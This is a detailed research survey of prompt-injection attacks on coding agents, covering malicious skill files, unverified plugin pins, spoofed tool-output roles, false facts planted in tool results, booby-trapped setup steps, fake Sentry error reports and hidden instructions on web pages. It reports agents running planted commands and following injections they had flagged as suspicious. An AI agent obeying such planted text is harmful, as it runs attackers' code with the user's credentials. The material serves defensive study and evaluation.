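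The quarter of skills that were flagged are not all malicious. About half of them had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying the exact version of a software package they depend on. Another 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which Liu and colleagues describe as strongly suggesting malicious intent or creating an immediate risk. But when they reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. Security-testing skills also inflate the figures because their normal work requires looking for credentials.

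Prompt injection was the least common of the four categories. The scan found it in 209 skills, or 0.7%, compared with 13.3% for patterns that could leak data, 11.8% for excessive privileges and 7.4% for risky dependencies. Liu and colleagues say the figure is low partly because prompt injection is rare and partly because manipulation in ordinary language is hard to detect.

The survey's own validation data also cast doubt on the 0.7%. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand to check the scanner, and the final labels marked 37 of them (18.5%) as containing prompt injection. The scanner caught 78.4% of those cases. At that rate, it should have found far more than 0.7% in the full collection, unless the 200 skills were very unusual. The researchers balanced the sample by marketplace and by features such as bundled scripts, but this seems unlikely to explain a 26-fold difference, so the survey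 is better evidence about risky code than about planted instructions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026, covering all of ClawHub and the top 100 on skills.sh. Their tools, which combined fixed rules with language models, reported at least one finding in the most serious class for 13.4% of the skills. The researchers confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study tested how skills behave and confirmed 157 malicious ones among 98,380. The security company PromptArmor used a much broader measure, counting every skill that used an outside package or web address.

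| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 1,046,413 | Any outside package or web address | 52.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Prompt injection | 0.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | A finding in the most serious class | 13.4% |
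| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Later study cited by Yang and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |

The last two rows are the closest to an estimate of how likely a skill is to be malicious, which is what most users want to know. They are probably undercounts, because marketplaces delete some malicious skills before researchers collect them and scanners miss others. They also don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because some skills have far more users than others.

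*Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share of skills flagged as suspicious also varies by marketplace, with 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A stricter scanner also flags more skills, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how much safer one marketplace is than another.

Risky installation commands appear more often in a skill's SKILL.md than in its installer scripts. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched almost 49,000 skills for these commands. After correcting for false matches, it estimates that about 910 skills had one in SKILL.md and about 40 had one in an installer script. Harnesses don't run commands from either place automatically. A command in SKILL.md runs only if the model reads it and proposes it as a tool call, so the model's judgement is part of the defence for most of these skills.

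### How often agents accept a malicious skill file

Yang and colleagues measured that judgement in a study with the Australian toll-road company Transurban. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to rehearse known attacks. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a routine setup step, alongside legitimate skills.

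The researchers put each file in a fresh repository and asked an agent to build a simple web app there. They tested Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI and Qwen3-Coder-Plus in Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba. The harness approved every action automatically, and each run lasted at most 120 seconds. They obtained 5,629 usable runs.

A run counted as a success for the attacker if the log showed that the agent had run the command or said it would. Three small language models judged each log by majority vote. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 95.5% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6% with Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues then added runs that the judges had marked as failures even though the agent had clearly committed to running the command, which raised the rates to 96.1% and 74.0%. The rates varied little with the model that had written the description.

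The three judges' individual figures for Qwen Code were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. They differed so much because Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step and then moved on without clearly accepting or refusing it. One of the researchers labelled 240 logs, mostly ones the judges had disagreed on, without seeing the judges' votes. These labels gave estimates of 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code, so the majority vote seems sound even though the individual judges were not.

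The rates that Yang and colleagues report for "exploited" runs show only how often an agent accepted the instruction in words, not how often it would have proposed the tool call, let alone how often the command would have had an effect. A separate check found evidence that the command had run in only one of 5,629 runs. The researchers blame the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they say cut agents off after they had announced their intention. But they also say that in trial runs 120 seconds was enough for an agent to either run the command or decline it, in which case we would expect more than one execution.

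The task probably raised the rates too. The user's request told the agent to read every file in the repository, learn what skills were available and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The agent therefore found the skill file mainly by following the request, rather than by choosing a skill from its description, as models usually do. Bouras and colleagues, who counted only actions that took effect, found a lower rate for skills. Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they used one simple style of attack, but the features described above probably inflated them.

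The agent identified the command as unsafe in only 112 runs, or 2% of the total. In half of the runs where Qwen Code did not accept the command, it never mentioned the setup step. In 74 runs, Qwen Code declined because the step had nothing to do with building a web app. This kind of refusal may be useful because it doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. It may also help explain why Qwen Code accepted only 38.5% of commands for sending data out of the machine, while Gemini CLI accepted 95.5%.

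### What review, signing and pinning can establish

A review shows that someone examined particular files at a particular time and found nothing wrong. Its value depends first on whether the reviewer saw what the model will see. Liu and colleagues describe a code-review skill with 312 stars on GitHub that contained instructions in HTML comments, which a web browser does not display. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that other malicious skills hide instructions. Because the rendered page and the raw text can differ, reviewers should read the raw text of every file in the skill.

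A skill can also pass automatic malware scans and still break an organisation's rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 29,257 skills that three scanners and an AI judge had all rated clean, and found 705 that instructed the agent to do something many operators forbid it to do unsupervised. Of those 705, 506 came from one company and contained the same installation line, and the other 199 came from 134 publishers. Most of these skills may be honest, but an organisation still has to enforce its rules when the agent acts.

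A skill's popularity is some evidence of its quality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no problems in their most serious class among the top 100 skills on skills.sh. But they warn that people can inflate download counts, and that some malicious skills had many downloads before they were removed.

Copying makes problems found in a review harder to fix. *GitSkills* (2026) found that 50.5% of the skill files collected from GitHub were exact copies of another file in the collection. If a reviewer finds a problem and the author corrects it, the correction doesn't reach people who copied the folder earlier. Exact copies are easy to identify by their fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents, but a copy with one altered line has a different fingerprint and needs its own review.

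A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these files and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show that the files are safe. In AIR's June test, a signature would have been valid because AIR wrote the skill. Signatures are more useful when someone else takes control of a skill. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions earlier research in which the company found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that people could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them. If the harness had already stored the original author's public key, it could reject a hijacker's update unless the hijacker had also stolen the private key.

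Pinning fixes a skill or plugin at one version, usually identified by a Git commit hash, a 40-character code for one exact snapshot of a repository. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, anyone who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. In the July campaign, pinning to a version that predated the attackers' malicious code would have kept that code out. However, pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, and someone has to review each new version before moving the pin.

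A pin also covers only the files in the snapshot. If a skill tells the agent to read a web page, the page's owner can change the text at any time without changing the hash. For this reason, pinning would not have stopped AIR's June test, and it would not keep a skill written in good faith from fetching a poisoned page. A reviewer can ask the author to put the outside material in the folder so that the pin covers it, but this isn't practical for news or other material that is supposed to change.

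### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not verify their plugin pins. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Plugins in these products are packages that can contain skills and other additions to the agent.

Each agent requested the version that the marketplace had pinned, but never checked that the files it received were that version. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The user did not need to click anything. A user was at risk only if a plugin's owner turned malicious or lost control of the repository.

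To fix this, the harness should check which version of the plugin is on disk after the download and stop if it isn't the pinned version. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI added one in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

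AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it benefits when people distrust the alternatives. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR also seems right that marketplaces could not fully solve the problem, because the agent downloads to the user's machine and only the agent can check the result there.

Plugin4Shell did not depend on prompt injection, because the substituted code could run without misleading the model. However, an attacker could have replaced a SKILL.md file in the same way. The version number in a test's settings is therefore not enough to identify the skill text the agent had, and the adapter should also record a fingerprint of the skill files on disk in each run.

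## Instructions in tool outputs

Project instruction files and skills are meant to direct the agent, while tool outputs are mostly meant to give it information. Model developers train their models to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs. But an agent has to act on much of what its tools return, and strangers can often get text into a log, an issue or an error message.

### How a tool result returns to the model

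The harness adds each tool result to the context as a message, and model providers label that message differently. OpenAI uses a separate tool role, the lowest-ranked of its roles. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return the result in a message with the user role, inside a block that marks it as a tool result and identifies the call it answers. If the tool fails, the error message goes in the same kind of block, with an error flag.

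In Anthropic's interface, a message with the user role can contain text the user didn't write, so the model has to use the block type to tell tool results from the user's own text. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks* advises developers to put third-party content only in tool results, because Claude is trained to be sceptical of instructions there. An adapter that pastes a tool's output into an ordinary user message loses this protection, and tests run through it could make the agent look more vulnerable than the real product.

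*Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, warns that an agent trusts its message history. If a program loads that history from a source the developer doesn't control, the history could include a forged tool result that misleads the model.

### When the model mistakes a tool output for the user

A label helps only if the model respects it and outside text can't be mistaken for it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither condition is certain. A chat template is a set of formatting rules that turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens and marks the message boundaries with special tokens that nothing else can produce. If a web page contains text that looks like one of these markers, the server converts it into ordinary tokens. The model could therefore always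 find a message's true role by looking back to the last special token and reading the role after it.

Ordinary training doesn't force a model to use this method. User messages usually read like requests and tool outputs like data, so a model can almost always identify roles correctly from style or from anything that resembles a boundary. Edelman and colleagues found that text in a tool output can exploit this to impersonate the user, which they call role spoofing.

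To test whether the source of a request matters, researchers gave six models the same malicious office tasks, both as user requests and as text in tool outputs. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from the tool, so the source made almost no difference. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 34.8% and 22.0%. The researchers did not filter the planted text as some tools do, so these rates describe the models rather than finished products.

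More training may not solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist text with a misleading style and another to resist text with a misleading structure. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. But the copy trained on structure was no better than before at resisting misleading style, and the copy trained on style improved only slightly at resisting misleading structure.

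Their proposed defence compares each message's true role, which the server has on record because it assembled the conversation, with the role the model has assigned. Asking the model for that role worked at first, but it was slow, and an attacker who expected the question could influence the answer. The researchers instead trained a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier. For each token, the probe takes a list of numbers h from inside the model and computes w·h + b, where the weights w and the offset b come from training. The result indicates whether the model is treating that token as tool output. If a passage came from a tool but the probe indicates that the model is treating it as something else, the server can flag it.

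The best probes were trained on conversations filled with random tokens and containing no attacks. With false alarms held to 1% or less, they caught more role spoofing than probes trained on examples of injections, probably because random text leaves a probe little to learn except how the model tracks roles.

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so the company running the model can use this defence, but a harness developer who uses the model through an API can't. The probe also detects only impersonation, so it won't flag a planted request that the model correctly recognises as tool output and follows anyway.

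### When the harness gives outside text a higher role

A model that reads every role label correctly can still be misled if the harness attaches the wrong one. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, then ran each one to see where its context came from. It confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 (64.9%) entered the context with the system role, 60 (21.3%) with the user role, 9 (3.2%) with the assistant role and only 30 (10.6%) with the tool role. These are counts of sources, so they don't show how much of the text in a typical context has each role.

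Codex and Claude Code give project instruction files the user role, while Cline, OpenCode, Qwen Code and several others give them the system role. Some harnesses also run commands themselves to describe the project and put the output in a system message. The same information would have the lowest priority if the model had requested it through a tool call.

Li, Cui and colleagues found that text planted in a low-priority source can get the agent to copy it into a source that the harness loads with more authority or in more projects. They call this context privilege escalation. The AutoRedClaw cases in which an agent wrote a stranger's rule into its own AGENTS.md fit this description. With GPT-5.5, 1,034 of the 1,761 routes that Li, Cui and colleagues tried changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

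They propose that vendors publish a context manifest for each agent, similar to a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software and which some companies already publish. The manifest would state where the context comes from, which role each source gets, how widely it applies and how the harness selects it. An organisation could use it to decide which sources to block. A tester could compare it with the context the adapter records and look for sources that no test covers.

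A manifest wouldn't stop an attack by itself, and it would have to change with each release. One written for Claude Code in August 2026 would have been wrong by late September, when Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md. The researchers are also discussing with vendors whether harnesses could load fewer sources and filter out text written to gain a higher role. The makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have already released changes in response to the researchers' reports.

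### Who can write to tool outputs

The tool role covers text from people with very different levels of access to a project.

| Source | Who can put text there | What the agent normally uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Source files, comments and READMEs | Whoever published the repository, and anyone whose changes reach it | Understanding the code and following build steps |
| Test and build output | Authors of the project's code and its dependencies | Finding and fixing failures |
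| Error messages | Authors of the failing program, and sometimes people whose input caused the error | Choosing a remedy |
| Logs | Often any user of the application, because logs can record what users typed | Diagnosing a fault |
| Issues and pull requests | On most public projects, anyone with an account | Reproducing a bug or reviewing a change |
| Descriptions from a tool server | The server's operator | Deciding when and how to call a tool |
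| Replies from a tool server | The operator, and anyone who can write to the data behind the server | Answering the question that prompted the call |

Users often want an agent's help deciding whether to accept an issue or pull request, so the agent reads it before anyone has accepted it. The Cline incident, which ended in stolen publishing credentials, began with a public issue.

The last two rows concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as issue trackers and databases. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more of these tools. It describes each tool so the model can decide when to call it, and it responds to the calls.

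Tool descriptions are an exception to the rule that tool text has low priority. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) reports that these descriptions normally sit in the system prompt. A hostile description can therefore influence a task even if the model never calls the tool. Reviewing descriptions has the same weakness as reviewing a skill that fetches its own instructions, because the operator of a remote server can change the descriptions after the review.

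Even if the operator of an issue tracker's MCP server is honest, the server's replies include whatever strangers write in the issues. Approving a server means trusting its operator, and that trust shouldn't extend to everyone whose text the server returns.

### When planted text falsifies facts

A single tool result often combines facts from a service with text from a stranger. When an agent reads a GitHub comment, the author's name comes from GitHub and the text comes from the author, but both arrive under one label. Choi and colleagues found that a stranger's text can pass for facts from the service, so that the agent does the user's task using false information. They call this agent data injection. They confirmed it in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports.

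Injected false facts are hard to catch because the agent is still trying to do what the user asked. If a developer tells it to apply only fixes from the project's maintainers, it may apply an attacker's fix because it mistakes the author for a maintainer. Choi and colleagues compared false facts with ordinary injected instructions using GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks. The instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases, and the false facts succeeded in 49.1% of 108 cases.

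Defences that look for hostile instructions did little to stop the attacks. A filter on incoming text flagged none of the 108 attacks. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request left the attack success rate at 45.4%. The three coding agents asked for approval before running commands, but the reasons they gave the user relied on the same false facts.

Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, cut the attack success rate to 22.2%. The agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Making field names unpredictable also helped, but it works only for some data formats.

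Only data-flow tracking, using a system called CaMeL, stopped every attack, and it did so only in strict mode. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin. When a model extracts a value from a comment, the value should keep the comment's label. Before a tool call runs, CaMeL checks whether its policy allows the call to use data with that label. In strict mode, it also tracks cases where untrusted data influenced the choice of action without appearing in the call. None of the 108 attacks succeeded in this mode, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. In normal mode, 23.1% of attacks succeeded, which the researchers traced to a bug that dropped labels when a model extracted values.

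Few developers would accept an agent that fails almost two thirds of its tasks. A narrower check may be enough for some facts. For example, a harness could look up a comment's author through GitHub's API and show the name in the approval request without passing it through a model. This would protect only the facts someone had thought to check, but authorship seems a good place to start because it matters in so many decisions about code.

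### A setup error that opened the machine

In the attacks above, the model misidentifies where text came from. A planted instruction can also work when the model identifies its source correctly, because the instruction looks like normal advice.

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, demonstrated this with Claude Code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who asks the agent to get a newly copied project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the required packages and got an error message that the project needed a setup step first. It ran that step, which was also in the notes, and this gave an outsider an interactive session on the machine with all the permissions of the developer's account, including access to any keys stored there.

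Nothing stopped the attack. The setup step fetched the malicious command from outside the repository when it ran, so a reviewer or scanner could not have found the command in the repository. The developer saw only routine setup messages.

The error message was accurate, since the project did need the step, and any competent developer might have followed it. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests would not have helped, because nothing about the message looked suspicious.

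OpenAI's question about NVIDIA's test also applies here because a person who ran the same step by hand would have lost control of the machine in the same way. Using an agent mainly removes a chance to notice the attack. Someone setting up an unfamiliar project might open the script before running it, but a developer who has given the job to an agent may never learn that there was a script. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrate that the attack is possible but don't report how often it works.

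They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it calls and anything the script downloads. Showing the script is practical, but the download is harder to show because a server can return different content when the agent checks and when the script runs. AIR did something similar when it changed its web page after the scanners had approved its skill. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, which in practice means running them somewhere without credentials.

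### False error reports

The 0DIN attack works only if a developer chooses the attacker's project. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed that an attacker can also reach developers working on their own code. It called this attack agentjacking.

Tenet used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website sends these reports using a key that is visible in its public code, so any visitor can find it and submit a false report. The developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent reads the false report through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the advice planted in it for Sentry's own guidance, and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*).

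Tenet reported an 85% success rate across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says this figure comes from controlled tests. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies also ran Tenet's test code. The second finding is more worrying because those agents belonged to real organisations with their own settings and security software.

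Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. The attack may not reach all of them, because a false report has no effect until someone connects an agent to Sentry and asks it to work on the errors.

Security software didn't catch the attack because the developer had authorised each step. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't help either, because they thought the injected advice came from Sentry and so didn't treat it as untrusted.

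Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. According to The Next Web, Sentry declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. The filter won't stop a differently worded report. But Sentry has a point, since a website can't keep secret a key that it sends to every visitor's browser, and the service has to accept reports from strangers' devices. Sentry could still mark more clearly which parts of a report came from outside, although the work on role spoofing suggests that the marks wouldn't always stop models from following instructions in those parts.

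Labels that record where text came from also have to survive when an agent rewrites that text. SecurityWeek reports a later Tenet attack in which Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, adopted a false fix from a planted report, and a coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. A label naming only the latest source would have correctly identified Seer but would not have shown that the fix came from the planted report.

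### How often models obey a planted log entry

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a single kind of tool output. It is a benchmark for agents that investigate faults in cloud systems, with 42 log entries and similar records stored in real Amazon cloud resources. Thirty-two contain a planted command, and the other ten are harmless controls, such as reports of resolved incidents.

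Shah tested eight models in April 2026, running each five times on every record, which gave 160 attack runs per model under each of three prompts. One prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems, another told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third told it to carry out fixes directly. The models could read the records normally, but the harness intercepted every command they proposed, so none ran. A run ended at the first command that matched a list of dangerous patterns.

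Shah counted a run as a hijack if its first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and also counted runs with any dangerous command. The first three columns of results below are for the prompt that allowed fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
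| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus proposed dangerous commands about as often on the harmless records as in the attack runs, so its 15.6% is not evidence that the planted text made it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet proposed no dangerous commands on the harmless records but proposed them in 31 of the 160 attack runs, so the planted text probably influenced it, even though Sonnet never copied the planted command. Llama often ran dangerous commands on harmless records, which would be a problem even if nobody attacked it.

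Sonnet's 0% is also less certain than it looks, partly because those 31 runs ended before Sonnet could go on to propose the planted command. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.3%. The upper end is the rate p at which 160 failures in a row would have a 2.5% probability, or (1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025. This calculation assumes that the 160 runs were independent, but they were five repeats of each of 32 records. If the repeats always gave the same result, there would be only 32 independent observations, and the upper end would be about 11%.

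Models that noticed an attack did not always resist it. Sonnet identified an injection in 115 of the 160 runs, including some in which it still proposed a dangerous command of its own. In one case, Gemini recognised that a planted command was suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data out, but proposed the rest, which would have changed a production setting. GPT-4o resisted one openly suspicious instruction in all five runs but, also in all five, followed another that read like routine advice. This fits the 0DIN result.

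Filters did no better than the weaker models. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor flagged none, and an open-source classifier flagged one attack and one harmless record. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results. The filters did flag the same instructions when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text, so testing a filter on isolated instructions will overstate how well it protects a working agent.

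Telling the models not to fix anything worked much better, bringing seven of the eight below 2%, whereas Tenet's warning about untrusted data failed. Shah's prompt probably worked better because it ruled out a whole kind of action, so the model didn't have to work out which text to trust. This suits an agent that only diagnoses problems, but not one that must repair them.

Llama still executed the planted command in 30% of runs after that instruction, so Shah recommends enforcing the limit outside the model. An agent whose tools can only read logs can't change a system, whatever the logs contain. For agents that need to make changes, Shah suggests asking a person to confirm each change and blocking the riskiest commands automatically.

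LogJack did not test finished products, and several of the models it tested were already old in April 2026. Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and did not validate the list of patterns that identified dangerous commands. The ranking of models therefore has limited use today, but the harmless controls and the separate count of copied commands would be worth keeping in any new test of this channel.

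## Instructions on web pages

An agent often chooses for itself which web pages to read, from search results that the developer has never looked at. (A web page may also have put the planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder described earlier, but that attack works through the instruction file.)

### From a search to the context

A coding agent usually needs two tool calls to read a page it doesn't already know. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the search tool returns only titles and addresses. The model picks a result and reads the page with a second tool, WebFetch. It therefore bases its choice mostly on text the site's owner wrote.

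Users rarely approve each page an agent fetches. Claude Code terminal sessions now start in a mode where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most fetches and can block them.

The fetch tool has to turn a web page into text the model can use. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, an independent analysis from October 2025, found that WebFetch converted the page's HTML to Markdown, a simple text format, and cut the result to 100 KB. If the page redirected to a different site, the tool returned the new address and let the model decide whether to fetch it. These details may have changed since.

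Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API get a different tool, the *Web fetch tool*, which puts a page's full text into the model's context unless the developer lets Claude write code to filter it first. The tool doesn't run a page's scripts, so it misses any text the scripts would add. It opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which makes it harder for a misled model to leak data by putting it in a made-up address, though Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

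An agent can also bypass its fetch tool. If Claude Code is allowed to run shell commands outside a sandbox, the model can download a page with an ordinary command and receive it as command output. Codex's commands have no network access by default, but its search tool still works, so text from the web may reach the model even if the developer has left the network off.

### Text that visitors don't see

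A web page's code can contain text that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, descriptions meant for search engines, and text hidden by styling. A fetch tool may keep some of this text and discard the styling, and the model then can't distinguish the hidden text from the visible article.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) collected injected instructions from public websites and found that about 87% of them were invisible to visitors. A developer who opens the page in a browser to check what the agent read will therefore usually find nothing wrong. The server may also send the agent a different page from the one the developer sees. WebFetch identifies itself in each request and asks for Markdown if the site offers it, which lets a dishonest site single out agents.

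Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the format of a page affects how models respond. They gave 13 models 100 pages, each with a different injected instruction, and asked for a summary of every page in each of four page formats.

| Format given to the model | Model followed the injected instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
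| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think that models resist better when the format preserves signs that the text was hidden. Failed runs also lower the rates for HTML and full responses, which were often too long for the model, because a model can't obey an instruction when the run fails. But leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had few failures, so the difference from plain text seems real.

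A fetch tool could discard whatever a browser would not display before converting the rest of the page. Agents would then not need to read raw HTML, which made a fifth of the runs fail. The tool would have to work out how the page looks, which is slower than stripping out the code, and visible instructions would still reach the agent.

The three small open models followed 8.0% of the instructions injected in plain text, and no other group of models exceeded 3.4%. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. The models only had to write a summary, so these figures don't measure how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

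### Live pages, cached pages and a separate reader

Fetching a live page gives the agent the latest documentation, but it also lets whoever controls the page change what the agent reads. AIR did this with its fake skill, changing the page after the scanners had approved the skill.

Codex avoids most live pages by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to injections in "arbitrary live content". OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, without a sandbox, search switches to live results by default. Users without a sandbox therefore also lose the protection of the index, unless they change the search setting back.

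In June 2026, Codex gained a mode between the two. It searches the live web but opens only pages that OpenAI's server has approved, according to *Indexed Web Search* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog.

A cached copy helps most against a page that someone has just changed, or one that shows agents something different from what it showed the indexer. It does little against instructions that have been on a page for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues searched for year-old archived copies of the injected pages in their study, and 65.8% of the copies they found already contained an injection. An index will include such pages unless its operator finds and removes them.

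For most pages, Claude Code instead has a second model read the page and answer a question from the main model, which receives only the answer. In recent versions, a helper agent does this for users who sign in with a claude.ai account. By default, it runs on Haiku, Anthropic's small and fast model. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_tools.web_fetch.web_fetch* describes the same design as the default in its toolkit, with an option to give the main agent the whole page in Markdown.

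This design should stop many crude injections, because an instruction unrelated to the question has to mislead the reader model before it can reach the main model. It also keeps the rest of the page out of the main model's context in later turns. But a misled reader model can include the attacker's request in its answer, which the main model might trust more than the page itself. Tenet's attack through Sentry's agent Seer worked in a similar way.

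The reader gives even less protection when the planted text answers the main model's question. If the question is how to install a package and the page gives malicious installation steps, a reader that reports the page accurately will include those steps.

A developer can also restrict fetching to named sites. This works well for an agent that needs only one product's documentation, but less well for GitHub, because most developers want their agents to read some projects there and anyone can publish one.

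### How common injected pages are

To estimate how common prompt injections are on the open web, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks. The URLs made up about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked the matches by hand, partly in groups of similar cases. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

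A search of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators had written about 81% of the injections. Only 220 came from users, for example in forum comments.

Most of the injections were not aimed at coding agents. The researchers added 3,312 injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, then sorted all 15,387 by purpose, allowing more than one purpose per injection.

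| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

The disruptive group included 157 attempts to get an agent to run a command. These and the instructions in the last row are closest to the attacks on coding agents described earlier. Many of the others are attempts by site owners to keep scrapers away. They still count as indirect prompt injection because they try to redirect somebody else's agent, but few would harm a developer whose agent obeyed.

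Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports similar findings from its own search of Common Crawl. Google found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and text meant to deter AI visitors, along with a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying counts, so the absolute increase could be small. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

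One in 124,000 is a minimum, because both teams searched for known phrases and Common Crawl leaves out most pages that require a login. The phrase searches would probably also miss requests that read like ordinary setup advice, the kind of attack most likely to work on a coding agent. 0DIN's error message, for example, contained nothing that resembled a prompt injection.

We also can't use the figure as the chance that an agent will encounter an injection on the next page it opens. That chance could be higher, because agents open pages that match a search, and an attacker can write a page to match searches that developers are likely to make. But Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, where an agent may do much of its reading.

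### An experiment on a personal website

In April 2026, Martin Monperrus ran a test on real visitors to his personal site (*Prompt Injection Experiment*, 2026). For 11 days, its pages contained one of three harmless prompts, chosen at random and invisible to people. Each prompt instructed AI agents to send a request to a logging script on the same site, with a code for the prompt and the agent's own name.

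The script logged 48 requests besides Monperrus's own tests. None contained both the code and a real name, so no visitor fully confirmed that it had followed the instructions. Eleven contained only the code (one table lists 10). Most of these came from visitors that identified themselves as GPTBot and Baiduspider, which collect pages for OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu.

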